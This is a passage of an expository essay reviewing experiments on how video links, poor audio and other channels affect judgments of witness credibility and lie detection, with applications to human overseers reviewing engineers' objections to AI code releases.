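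The Scottish Government review gives the number of jurors as 1,201, the same number it gives for a 1995 study by Ann Tobey, Gail Goodman and others that had similar results. The two publications probably describe the same jurors, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Holly Orcutt and colleagues did find the pattern again in 2001, with 987 jurors, in an experiment where some of the children were lying as instructed. Jurors rated children who testified over closed circuit as less accurate, less honest and less intelligent than children in the courtroom.

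In a Swedish experiment reported in Landström's doctoral thesis, *CCTV, Live and Videotapes* (2008), 240 adults watched children testify in person, over a two-way live link or on a recording. They rated the children they saw in person most favourably, those on the live link next and those on the recording least favourably. In another experiment, four cameras filmed the same interviews at the same time, and 256 adults each watched the footage from one camera. Viewers rated children in long shots more favourably than children in closer shots, and children in close-up seemed to them to be thinking harder. Since all the footage showed the same interviews, the framing alone must have changed how the children came across.

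Framing gets little attention in practice. The Scottish Government review notes that courtroom screens are often too small or too far away to watch comfortably. It also cites an Australian study in which nearly a third of 277 real jurors had trouble seeing or hearing recorded testimony. Video links in real courtrooms may therefore be worse than those in most of these experiments.

### Adult witnesses

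Adults lose credibility on video too, at least in some settings. In the first experiment in Landström's thesis, 122 mock jurors judged people who had witnessed a staged car accident, some of whom were lying. Jurors who watched in person thought the witnesses were more honest than jurors who watched on video did. The in-person jurors also believed they remembered the testimony better, but they didn't. An overseer who meets the engineer in person may likewise be too sure that she has understood him.

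Landström and colleagues (2018) provide the most detailed figures in *Credibility judgments in context*. They had 172 Swedish police trainees watch an actress, either live or on video, play a complainant describing an assault by her boyfriend. They told the trainees that the complainant was real. The actress either cried or stayed composed, and her story either matched or contradicted a written summary of what the complainant had told the police.

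Trainees who saw her live believed her more than those who saw her on video. The difference was 0.38 on a standardised scale combining two measures of belief, or about 0.42 within-group standard deviations (partial η² = 0.042). At that size, a randomly chosen live viewer would believe her more than a randomly chosen video viewer about 62% of the time. The 90% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.66 standard deviations, so the effect could be slight or substantial.

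In the contradictory version, she changed the time of the assault, the room it happened in and the type of violence. Together, these contradictions lowered her score by 0.28 on the same scale. The estimated drop from appearing on video was larger, but the two estimates are too close to say confidently that video had the greater effect.

The interval probably understates the uncertainty. Trainees watched in groups of about 20, and the comparison rests on four live performances and two recordings. If the actress playing the complainant was slightly flat in one recording, that affected everyone who watched it. Live and video viewers agreed about how upset she was when she cried, but when she was composed, video viewers thought her much less upset (3.75 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale). Video may hide mild distress, or the performances may have differed. Landström and colleagues think that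 after so much rehearsal any differences between performances would be too small to explain the result, which is plausible but hard to check.

Every trainee received the boyfriend's denial as a written summary, so they were weighing a person against a text. This makes the study closer to AI oversight than most of this research. The person did better when she was in the room. The denial was brief and the same for everyone, so the study could not test whether a long, fluent text would have changed that.

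Experiments on adult complainants in rape trials found no such effect. Natalie Taylor and Jacqueline Joudo showed 210 Australian volunteers a 75-minute live re-enactment in which the complainant appeared in person, over a video link or on a recording. Some jurors said they wanted to see her in person, but their perceptions and verdicts didn't vary systematically with the channel. Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro ran a similar experiment with 160 people in England. According to the Scottish Government review, 35% of jurors believed the complainant before deliberation when she testified in the courtroom, compared with 39% when she testified from outside it. With samples of that size, the true rate for testimony from outside the courtroom could be anywhere from about 11 points lower to 19 points higher.

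Expert testimony may be a better model for an engineer's objection, since the listener cares mainly about the reasoning. Jones, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Does Convenience Come with a Price?*, recruited 275 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to watch a forensic psychologist testify in a courtroom, by videoconference or by telephone. The researchers had predicted that the telephone would do worst, but people's perceptions of the expert didn't differ across the three. Jones (2023), in a dissertation of the same title, also reports negligible differences in the decisions people based on the testimony.

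But every participant watched a recording on their own device, so the experiment compared a video of an expert in a courtroom with a video of her appearing there by link. It didn't test the effect of being in the same room as her. The telephone comparison is more informative because it removed the expert's face, and participants didn't seem to judge her less favourably without it. The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. With about 92 people in each condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on the Swedish police trainees.

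### Social presence as an explanation

The usual explanation for these effects is social presence, the sense of dealing with a real person. On this account, listeners feel warmer towards a speaker when the channel conveys more of her, and people tend to believe those they feel warmly towards. Speakers should therefore be believed most in person, then over live video, then in a recording, with the telephone near the bottom because it carries no picture.

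Landström's experiment with 240 adults produced the first three steps of that order. Her later experiment with police trainees also supports the idea that warmth is involved. Live viewers felt more compassion for the complainant, were keener to get to know her and were less inclined to avoid her. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through such reactions:

total effect = compassion + approach + avoidance + remainder = 0.145 + 0.069 + 0.092 + 0.070 = 0.376

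About four-fifths of the effect thus went through the three feelings, and the remainder was not statistically significant. But the trainees reported their feelings after judging her credibility. Someone who had already decided that she was lying would naturally feel less compassion for her, which would produce the same figures. As Landström and colleagues acknowledge, figures like these are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

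Other results fit less well. Jones and colleagues measured social presence directly and found that people who felt more of it thought better of the expert. Since the channel made no difference to how people rated her, some viewers may have liked her more than others did, whatever the channel. In *The effect of initial meeting context and video-mediation on jury perceptions* (2008), Fullwood and colleagues tried to add presence to a video by having some viewers meet the eyewitness briefly first. They showed her to 60 students in person, on video, or on video after the meeting. The students thought worse of her on video, and the meeting didn't significantly help. In a 2001 experiment by Tye Eaton and colleagues, a child on a live link seemed less credible than a child on a recording, the reverse of Landström's order.

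Jurors' expectations, rather than physical presence, could explain some of the findings about children. Bradley McAuliff and Margaret Bull Kovera asked 261 people eligible for jury service how a child would behave when testifying over a link. Respondents expected her to be more confident and less fidgety than a child in court. Studies of real trials found no reliable difference of that kind, so a child testifying over a link may lose credibility because she looks less relaxed than jurors expect.

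Social presence therefore seems to explain the most in cases where someone describes being hurt and the judge's sympathy matters. It explains much less about expert evidence. An engineer who objects to a code release wants the overseer to consider an argument, and there is little reason to expect the overseer's compassion for him to affect the verdict much. Presence might affect his credibility in other ways, such as how sure of himself he seems, but these experiments did not test that.

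### Ratings move more often than verdicts

Several of the laboratory experiments recorded both what people thought of the witness and what they decided.

| Experiment | People judging | Ratings of the witness on a screen | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues | 1,201 community members | Less credible | No significant difference |
| Orcutt and colleagues | 987 community members | Less accurate and honest | Less inclined to convict before deliberation, no significant difference after |
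| Taylor and Joudo | 210 community members | No systematic difference | No systematic difference |
| Ellison and Munro | 160 community members | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| Fullwood and colleagues | 60 students | Less believable | No difference in convictions |
| Jones | 275 people online | Negligible difference (expert) | Negligible difference |

One reading is that people notice the screen, mark the witness down a little and then decide on the evidence. There is some support for this in a 1994 experiment by David Ross and colleagues. They showed 300 students a whole simulated trial, and the child's channel made no difference to verdicts. When they showed it to another 300 and asked for a verdict straight after the child's testimony, students were significantly more likely to convict if she had testified in open court. The rest of the trial may have diluted the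 effect. (All the students watched on videotape, so what mattered was the arrangement they saw in the trial and not a screen of their own.)

Alternatively, most of these experiments may have been too small to detect a change in verdicts, which are a much less sensitive measure than ratings. Suppose a judge convicts whenever the witness's credibility passes some threshold, and half of those who see her live convict. If video lowers her credibility by 0.42 standard deviations, the share who convict drops to Φ(−0.42), or about 34%, where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. An experiment needs around 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, compared with about 90 to detect the change in ratings that caused it. If other evidence halves the effect on the verdict, the conviction rate falls only to about 42%, and the experiment needs roughly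 560 people in each group.

Fullwood and colleagues had about 20, so they could reliably have detected only a very large change, such as the conviction rate rising from 50% to 90%.

Deliberation leaves even fewer independent observations, because the answers of jurors who have discussed a case and agreed on a verdict are no longer independent. Ellison and Munro's 160 participants formed 20 juries, five for each way of testifying. With so few juries, a difference between two conditions would be significant on a standard exact test only if it were as large as, for example, five convictions in one and one in the other. Taylor and Joudo had about 18 juries for 18 combinations of conditions. Orcutt's 987 jurors formed about 82 juries, enough to detect a change of around 30 percentage points in jury verdicts but not one of 10.

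In Orcutt's study, jurors leaned against convicting when the child testified by closed-circuit television, but after half an hour's discussion the difference was no longer significant. Discussion may have corrected the bias. But it also turned 987 fairly separate opinions into a few dozen group decisions, and that smaller sample alone could make a real effect non-significant. Overall, the experiments make a huge effect on verdicts unlikely, but they provide little evidence for or against an effect of five or ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to anyone making thousands of such decisions.

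### Why reviewers disagree

In *Seeing is believing?*, Given-Wilson and Memon (2022) searched systematically for research on how credible people seem live and by video in legal settings, and found nine papers. With so few papers, reviewers' conclusions depend heavily on which studies they give the most weight.

Some legal scholars who want courts to try holding trials online rank the evidence by design, with randomised field trials first, laboratory experiments second and court records last. The top tier consists of the 2001 job-interview trial and the two telemedicine trials, none of which found any harm from video. The scholars consider the Cook County and asylum findings weak because the courts didn't assign people at random. They conclude that worries about dehumanising people on screen are probably misplaced, but they want courts to run randomised trials to check.

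The Brennan Center reached a more cautious conclusion by giving most weight to the bail and deportation records and the experiments on child witnesses. The Center for Court Innovation and National Legal Aid and Defender Association (2020) also urged caution. They drew on medical and workplace research too, but they examined the conversation as well as the decision, and concluded that video can make it harder for people to speak up and to understand and relate to each other.

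Ranking studies by design helps show which ones establish cause and effect, but not whether a study addresses the right question. Even in a perfectly randomised telemedicine trial, the doctor and patient want the same outcome, and the scholars who rely on these trials admit that none of them resembles a hearing with two opposing sides. The court records come from the right setting, but they mix the effect of the screen with the effects of rushed hearings and missing lawyers. The laboratory experiments are the most relevant evidence on the narrow question of whether a judge believes someone less on a screen, though both camps treat them as secondary.

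Reviewers disagree about the laboratory experiments as well. Landström and colleagues call the advantage of live testimony robust. The Scottish Government review says that an earlier paper by Landström's group went too far in claiming real-life implications, because the participants were students who heard a single statement, with no surrounding trial or jury discussion. Both cite the 1994 experiment by Ross and colleagues, which offers some support to each because it found an effect when students decided immediately but none when they saw the whole trial.

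The Scottish objection is reasonable for courts, since real juries deliberate and hear the rest of the case. It is much less reassuring for AI oversight. An overseer who hears one objection to a release on a video call and approves the release ten minutes later, with nobody to discuss it with, is in nearly the same position as Landström's students.

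## Experiments on sound and picture quality

An engineer's voice may echo on a call, or his picture may freeze, but neither fault affects whether his objection is right. Experiments on signal quality keep the speaker and the words the same and change only the recording. If ratings then differ, the cause can't be a missing lawyer, a weaker case or a speaker who says less on screen, any of which could explain the differences in the court records.

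### Why a bad line might cost a speaker credibility

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in a message. Suppose an echo makes the engineer harder to follow. The overseer notices the extra effort but is only vaguely aware of its cause. Because she is thinking about his argument and not his microphone, she concludes that the argument is muddled or that he doesn't know what he is talking about.

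When a message is hard to follow, it is often reasonable to trust it less. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021) points out that a convoluted message is harder to follow than a logical one. But people notice the difficulty much more readily than its cause, which can also be hard-to-read handwriting, an awkward font or an unfamiliar accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, *Metacognitive experiences as information*, 2021). Written channels can therefore have the same problem. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were less likely to believe claims printed in a colour that barely stood out from the background.

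Research on accents supports the link between effort and judgment. *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* reports that people rated speakers as less warm and less competent when understanding them took more effort. Perhaps listeners expect speakers to make themselves understood and blame them when they don't. Or perhaps the effort is unpleasant, and the irritation makes listeners judge the speaker more harshly. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* also describes this second explanation.

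Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue, however, that ease of processing raises people's opinion of something only if it leads them towards a belief they want to hold. An overseer who badly wants to release the code today may not warm to an engineer who clearly explains why it can't be released.

### Witnesses with an echo

Bild and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 195 people recruited online imagined they were jurors and listened to two boys, aged 10 and 11. Each boy spoke for about two minutes, one about a trip to the cinema and the other about a doctor's check-up. Every listener heard one boy with an added echo, as if he were in a large room, and the other with the background noise removed and the voice brightened. The researchers varied which boy had the echo and which boy spoke first.

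Listeners rated how credible, reliable and trustworthy each boy was on five-point scales. The boy with clear sound averaged 4.07 and the boy with the echo 3.72. Cohen's d expresses a gap like this in units of the typical spread of people's ratings, so that researchers can compare results from different scales:

d = (average with clear sound − average with poor sound) / standard deviation

The gap is 0.35 points and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so d is about 0.40. The paper reports 0.32, which is probably an error, because 0.40 is also the midpoint of its confidence interval. These figures exclude 38 people who couldn't say what one of the boys had talked about, but including them gave the same pattern.

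The echo was obvious to listeners, who rated the boys' speech 4.07 out of five for ease of understanding in the clear recording and 2.01 in the echoing one. The clear version was also better than an ordinary recording, so the experiment probably overstates how much an echo hurts a speaker compared with average sound.

The second experiment used the same recordings but tested memory. After each clip, listeners read 20 statements and said which matched the testimony. With clear sound, they recognised 72% of the accurate statements and wrongly accepted 32% of the inaccurate ones. With the echo, the figures were 66% and 38%. The difference in memory was d = 0.44.

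Applying the signal detection formulas to those averages gives a d′ of about 1.05 for clear sound and 0.72 for the echo, while c hardly changes. (d′ measures discrimination and is not an effect size like d.) So the echo made people worse at distinguishing what the boy had said from what he hadn't, without making them more inclined towards either answer. That is a different task from judging whether a statement is true, but an overseer who misremembers an objection is badly placed to judge its truth.

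Bild and colleagues suggest that motivation matters, because the echo impaired memory most when it came in the first clip, before listeners knew there would be a memory test. The gap in d′ was 0.90 in that order, but only about 0.12 in size when the echo came in the second clip, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A simpler explanation is that an echo always lowers d′ by around 0.4 or 0.5, and knowing about the test raises it by about as much for whichever clip comes second. The two effects would then add up when the echo comes first and nearly cancel when it comes second. If so, telling overseers to pay attention might improve their memory of every speaker, but they would still remember the one with poor audio less well.

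### Two witnesses who contradict each other

People could discount a witness they can't hear well just because they forget what the witness said. The third experiment addressed this possibility, and it also gave two opposing speakers audio of unequal quality. British participants read a 2,147-word summary of a case in which a parent's car had hit a child outside a school. They rated the driver's guilt from 0 to 100 for negligent driving and again for dangerous driving. Then they heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness disagree about how far away the car had been when the child ran into the road. One witness's audio had an echo. After hearing both, participants rated the driver's guilt again.

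Bild and colleagues asked participants what distance each witness had given and, to hold memory constant, based the main analysis on the 118 of 205 who recalled both correctly. These participants still rated the witness with clear audio higher, by 3.60 to 3.18 (d = 0.55). Those who heard the defence clearly also moved towards innocence in their guilt ratings, compared with those who heard the prosecution clearly.

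The paper gives the size of this effect as a partial eta squared of .05. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a result that goes with one factor, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors in the analysis:

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Here, about 5% of that variation was associated with which witness had the clear sound. For two groups of similar size, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations, similar to the effects on ratings and memory. The 90% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The gap is also between two groups in which the witnesses' channels were completely swapped. If people would have fallen halfway between those groups when both witnesses had the same sound, then one witness's advantage accounted for about half the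 gap. But no group heard both witnesses with equal sound, and most of the movement occurred among people who heard the defence clearly.

The memory test covers only one number from each witness, and someone can remember "20 metres" but forget why the witness was so sure. Dropping 87 people after random assignment may also have made the two groups less comparable, though the effect on witness ratings also appeared in the full sample.

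Bild and colleagues also conclude that impressions of the witnesses fully explained the effect of sound quality on the final ratings for negligent driving, but their figures are less clear-cut. Adjusting for impressions of the prosecution witness reduces the coefficient for sound quality from 0.226 to 0.154, so about two-thirds of the effect remains. The remaining effect is not statistically significant, but in a sample of 118 that is weak evidence that there is none. Sound quality may have affected how much weight people gave the evidence in ways that their ratings of the witness didn't capture.

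An engineer's objection has more in common with a technical talk than with an account of a road accident. An earlier study, Newman and Schwarz's *Good Sound, Good Research*, used conference talks and radio interviews with scientists. According to USC Today, 97 people watched short extracts from an engineering talk and a physics talk, one with good sound and one with poor sound. When the sound was poor, they rated the talk as worse, the speaker as less intelligent and less likeable, and the research as less important. In Jones and colleagues' experiment on expert testimony, by contrast, people thought no less of a forensic psychologist when they couldn't see her. Bad sound may therefore lower people's opinion of an expert more than having no picture does, although no single experiment has compared the two.

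### Tinny microphones

Brian Scholl, a psychologist at Yale, became interested in sound quality after an online faculty meeting about a contentious issue. He told Michigan Public (2025) that a colleague he nearly always agreed with was using an old laptop's microphone and seemed less convincing than usual. Another colleague, whom he usually disagreed with, had joined from a home recording studio, and Scholl kept thinking that this colleague was right.

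Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*. More than 5,100 people took part online, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. The speakers, some human and some synthetic, applied for a job, introduced themselves as a possible date or described a car accident. The researchers filtered half of the job recordings, for example, to mimic the tinny sound of a cheap computer microphone. Each person heard one recording and rated the speaker with a slider. Those who heard the tinny version rated the speaker as less hireable, less attractive as a date, less credible and less intelligent.

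The researchers also had some listeners transcribe the recording to make sure they had understood the words, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on missing part of the message. It doesn't depend on comparison with a better microphone either, since nobody heard two recordings. In the job experiments, the applicant read a statement of less than half a minute, and listeners rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to hire him. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, give the averages as 76.0 for clear sound and 68.5 for tinny sound.

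A student replication in December 2025 did not find the effect. Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, tested 248 people with the original job recordings and included 217 in the analysis.

| Experiment | Voice | Judgment | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues | Human | Hireable | 600 | 0.35 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues | Synthetic | Hireable | 1,200 | 0.43 |
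| Walter-Terrill and colleagues | Synthetic | Intelligent | 1,200 | 0.20 |
| Barnstone | Both | Hireable | 217 | 0.14 |
| Barnstone | Both | Intelligent | 217 | 0.07 |

The replication is too small to overturn the original result. Its 95% confidence interval for hireability runs from a 3-point advantage for the tinny recording to a 9-point advantage for the clear one, so it includes the original gap of about 7.5 points. The average of the three hireability results, weighted by precision, is a d of about 0.38, compared with 0.40 without the replication.

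Barnstone also changed the short sample that listeners played to set their volume before the main recording. In the original experiments, people who were about to hear the tinny recording heard a tinny sample, but in the replication everyone heard a clear one. Listeners who went from clear to tinny sound may have realised that the recording was at fault and made allowances. The replication did find a large difference between voices. People rated the human applicant about 15 points more hireable than the synthetic one, so how the voice was produced mattered more than the simulated microphone.

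### How bad the sound has to be

Schütze and colleagues looked for the point at which sound quality starts to matter. They showed 299 people in Switzerland short videos of AI-generated avatars applying for a sales job, with high, medium or low sound quality. Applicants with low-quality sound scored 6.4 points lower out of 100 than those with high-quality sound, close to the gap in the American study. Scores for medium and high quality did not differ significantly. *Sounds Two Good*, a conference poster by Kaczmarek and Kelley (2025), also reports differences in hiring between low and medium quality, and in starting salary offers between low and high.

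These results suggest that better sound stops helping the speaker past some point, which would make a minimum standard for calls more useful than studio microphones for everyone. But the Swiss experiment doesn't show where that point is. A program that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech, on a scale up to five, gave the medium recordings 4.68 and the low ones 2.13. A second program predicted that people wouldn't hear any difference between the medium and high recordings, so the participants may have treated the two alike because they sounded alike. The experiment didn't test the range between 2.13 and 4.68, where many real calls probably fall.

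Sound quality was also only weakly related to how well applicants did. Across the medium and low recordings, the first program's scores correlated with the employability ratings at only 0.26. Schütze and colleagues suggest that differences in the avatars' voices and manner of speaking mattered too.

### Frozen pictures and warnings

Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018), in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, degraded the picture as well as the sound. Four actors played candidates for a legal secretary job in simulated Skype interviews of two or three minutes. The researchers edited a copy of each interview to add freezes, distorted lighting and background static without losing any words. Each participant saw two candidates in good quality and two in poor quality. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 97 people in the first experiment rated the candidates'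 hireability at 6.91 in good quality and 6.31 in poor quality (d = 0.42). They liked the candidates about equally in good and poor quality, so the lower hireability ratings didn't just reflect a general dislike.

In a second experiment, another 96 people were first told that research had found sound and picture quality could affect assessments, and were asked not to let it bias them. They still rated candidates higher with a good connection (6.91) than with a poor one (6.35, d = 0.47). The warning clearly didn't remove the bias, though both experiments are too small to rule out that it helped somewhat. Across the two experiments, 162 people gave their highest rating only to candidates in one kind of video, and for 64% of them it was the kind with a good connection.

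This is a little surprising, because people usually rely less on a feeling of difficulty once they know that it comes from something irrelevant. But people can know about a bias without knowing how large a correction to make. Fiechter and colleagues also asked participants to press a button whenever it appeared on the screen, which may have left them too distracted to make allowances. Some may not have wanted to ignore the bad connection because they thought a well-prepared candidate would have tested it first. An overseer could easily hold a bad connection against the engineer on the train for the same reason. A warning at the moment the line breaks up might work better than one at the start, but these experiments didn't test that.

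The video background behind a speaker probably matters less. In *Virtual first impressions*, Cook, Thompson and Ross (2023) showed 167 people photographs of faces against six video-call backgrounds. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, faces averaged 4.63 in front of a bookcase, 4.49 in front of a blank wall, 4.38 in a living room and 4.30 in front of a novelty picture. Participants judged strangers from photographs alone. Cook and colleagues note that earlier studies using video interviews found no effect of background, perhaps because people who can hear the applicant pay less attention to it.

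### Whether the effects last beyond a brief rating

Nearly all of these results come from people who listened for a few minutes at most, then gave a rating on a slider with nothing at stake. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that real hiring decisions have higher stakes and involve many more factors. Fiechter and colleagues say it is unclear how much the quality of the connection would matter to an employer who also had a CV and references.

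Other information should at least dilute the effect. Suppose an overseer would block half of all releases if every engineer had a clear line, and that a bad line lowers her impression of the engineer by 0.4 standard deviations. If she decides on that impression alone, she blocks about 34% when the line is bad. If she instead gives it a quarter of the weight and gives the rest to logs and test results, which vary as much as her impressions but independently of them, her overall judgment shifts by only about 0.13 standard deviations and she blocks 45%. This five-point difference from the clear-line rate would be very hard to notice in any one review, but over a thousand reviews it would mean about 50 more releases.

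Bild's third experiment provides some evidence that the effect can persist when people have other information, since participants had read a long case summary and already formed a view of the driver's guilt. But the summary took only about five minutes to read, and the two witnesses were the only new evidence, so the experiment was not much like a hiring process or a full safety review.

A longer conversation could weaken the effect or strengthen it. In the accent research, listeners rated speakers as more competent after hearing more of them, and listeners might get used to a tinny microphone in the same way. A line that drops words at random is harder to get used to. Bild and colleagues also cite work from 2000 by Gillian Wilson and Angela Sasse, who found that bad microphones and heavy dropouts made listeners less comfortable and produced signs of physical stress. By the end of a two-hour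 review, an overseer may be used to the engineer's microphone, or she may be tired enough to want the call to end.

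## Lie detection: does seeing the speaker help?

The usual defence of in-person testimony is that a judge must watch a witness to know whether he is lying. American court procedure reflects this idea, since witnesses normally appear before the jurors and one set of model instructions tells jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". The defence holds only if liars behave visibly differently from honest people, judges can recognize the difference, and being in the room shows judges more of it than a video link or a transcript would.

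### How often people spot a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without lie detectors or special training. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements of just under a minute, half of them true. On average, judges were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They believed 61% of the truths and caught 47% of the lies. The average d′ was 0.24, about half that of the starting judge in the earlier invented example.

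The first two columns of figures in the table are Bond and DePaulo's averages for three media. The last two follow from them if half the statements were true:

truths believed = correct + judged true − 50

lies believed = judged true − correct + 50

| Medium | Correct | Judged true | Truths believed | Lies believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% | 53% | 52% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% | 62% | 56% |
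| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% | 60% | 52% |

(The last two columns are approximate, because more studies reported accuracy than reported how often people judged a statement true.)

People who watched silent video were essentially guessing, and they were also the most likely to think the speaker was lying. Both problems largely disappeared when people could hear the speaker. In experiments that directly compared sound alone with sound and video, people who also saw the speaker were more accurate by only 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.11).

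Bond and DePaulo give no overall percentages for transcripts, but they do compare them directly with other formats. People who read transcripts were more accurate than people who watched silent video, by 0.28 standard deviations, and about as accurate as people who could hear the speaker. They believed speakers less than people who watched video with sound did, by 0.32 standard deviations, but this figure is shaky because it comes from only five comparisons. If it is right, judges who read a transcript instead of watching video with sound are less likely to believe the speaker but no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

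### From the recording to the room

Most of the judges who had both picture and sound watched a recording. Bond and DePaulo's closest test of physical presence is a set of studies in which the judge talked to the speaker. These judges called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for people who watched someone else's conversation. They were right 52% of the time, and the observers 54%. In controlled experiments, people also believe a speaker more when they are talking to him, with no reliable difference in accuracy. Bond and DePaulo suggest that this is because people don't like to imply that the person they are dealing with is a liar. These results fit the higher ratings that witnesses often get in person, but the conversation studies don't separate the effect of being in the room from that of having a conversation.

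Experiments with child witnesses do isolate the effect of the screen, and the Scottish Government review describes several that tested lie detection. In Holly Orcutt's experiment, jurors were no more likely to detect a lying child in open court than over closed-circuit television. Gail Goodman and colleagues (2006) had 370 mock jurors watch a trial about whether a man had touched a child during a game. Half the children were telling the truth, and jurors were poor at judging which ones, both live and on videotape. In the Swedish experiment that compared testimony given live, by video link and on a recording, half of the children had only imagined the encounter they described, and the adults' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three. Any one of these experiments could have missed a small advantage for live testimony, but a large one would probably have shown up in at least one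 of them.

Evidence on text is more mixed. In *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication* (2015), one player divided a sum of money and could lie to the other about how much there was. The other player caught lies better over text chat than face to face, and was equally inclined to believe the first player either way. Players whose partner seemed dishonest became more suspicious, but this only made them worse at recognising the truth. Big Think's *Can Honesty Survive the Net?* reports that Jeff Hancock of Cornell University found the opposite, with liars giving themselves away more face to face than in any other medium.

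*I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), the newest of these experiments, found no effect of format. It had 246 people judge eight short accounts of bad experiences, four of them invented, as audio, transcript or video. Averaged across truths and lies, their accuracy was 50% with audio, 49% with a transcript and 47% with video. They called about 60% of the accounts true in every format, so transcripts did not make them more suspicious. With about 650 judgments per format, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point difference in accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that judges need to see a speaker's face.

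### Why gaze and fidgeting mislead

A 2003 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Bella DePaulo and colleagues covered 158 possible cues to lying and found that looking away, fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words are not reliable signs. Yet in 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars was that they look away. Many liars lack the nervousness people expect of them, and many honest people are nervous, especially if they are afraid that nobody will believe them.

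According to Bond and DePaulo's figures, viewers of silent video judged 54% of speakers honest when the speakers had no particular reason to care about being believed, but only 47% when they had a strong motive to be believed. Sound-only studies found no such difference. An engineer who has staked his reputation on an objection may therefore look less honest on camera just because being believed matters to him.

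It isn't clear, though, that people really judge by gaze. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared what people say they look for with the behaviour that correlated with their verdicts. Eye contact correlated only weakly with being judged a liar (−0.15), while seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) correlated much more strongly. This could count against the engineer on the train, since listeners also rate people with poor microphones as less intelligent. But these studies didn't test whether a bad line makes an honest speaker seem like a liar.

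Hartwig and Bond used a *lens model*, which separates the quality of the cues from the judge's use of them. Its main term is:

accuracy ≈ G × R_e × R_s

R_e is how well the available cues predict whether the speaker is lying, R_s is how well they predict the judge's verdict, and G is how closely the two predictions match. All three are at most 1, so even a judge who uses every cue perfectly can't do better than R_e. Hartwig and Bond found that the two predictions match very closely. They concluded that judges fail to detect lies mainly because liars and honest people behave so similarly, and only rarely because the judges rely on the wrong cues. If so, clearer video or being in the courtroom won't help much, because the speaker's behaviour contains little information about whether they are lying.

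What people say is somewhat more informative. Liars talk for less time and give fewer details, and their stories are a little less plausible and less logically ordered. This is probably partly because liars have to invent details and keep them consistent, while honest speakers can draw on memory. The correlation between lying and the number of details is still only −0.20. Judges do pick up on detail, which has a correlation of −0.37 with judging someone to be lying. But when Bogaard and colleagues asked people about ten valid verbal cues, most picked the right direction for only two.

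A transcript preserves all of these verbal cues, so a written channel keeps most of what is useful. But the cues work poorly on AI output, because a language model can write a detailed, plausible and well-ordered account of something false as easily as of something true. An overseer who has learned to trust detail in people may therefore trust it too much in an AI system.

The demeanour argument also barely applies to honest mistakes, which are probably more common than lies in a dispute about code. An engineer who has misread a log believes what he is saying and has nothing to hide. In a 1992 experiment described in the Scottish Government review, Brian Clifford and colleagues had observers watch children, either live or on a screen, answer questions about a classroom incident eight months earlier. The observers' ratings had little relation to the children's accuracy in either condition.

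### Professionals and groups

Police officers, judges and others who meet liars at work are no better at detecting lies than anyone else. In the 20 direct comparisons Bond and DePaulo found of professionals and lay people judging the same statements, lay people did better by 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.11 in their favour to 0.06 in favour of the professionals. Across all the studies, professionals judged 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for others. Experience on the job seems to make people more suspicious without making them better at distinguishing lies from truths.

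Familiarity with the speaker may help a little. Judges who had seen the speaker beforehand were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. An overseer who has worked with the engineer for years might have a similar advantage, but in the wider set of studies people were also more inclined to believe familiar speakers.

Having groups judge is a more promising idea. The legal scholars who want courts to try online trials cite a 2015 study in which groups consistently caught lies better than individuals, apparently because members learned from one another's observations. They also cite research in which only groups whose members already knew each other did better than individuals. Members of a safety team, unlike most jurors, know each other.

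### Higher stakes and better questions

Defenders of live testimony can reasonably reply that these experiments don't resemble a trial, because many of the lies were trivial and the judges usually couldn't ask questions.

The evidence on stakes supports the reply only slightly. In the 20 studies Bond and DePaulo found that varied how much speakers wanted to succeed, people told lies from truths slightly better when the speakers were motivated (d = 0.17). But across the whole literature, accuracy was 53% for unmotivated speakers and 54% for motivated ones, and studies of serious lies gave results in the same range. Bogaard and colleagues discuss a 2014 experiment in which some of the speakers were killers hiding their crimes. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who watched the speakers and people who read transcripts.

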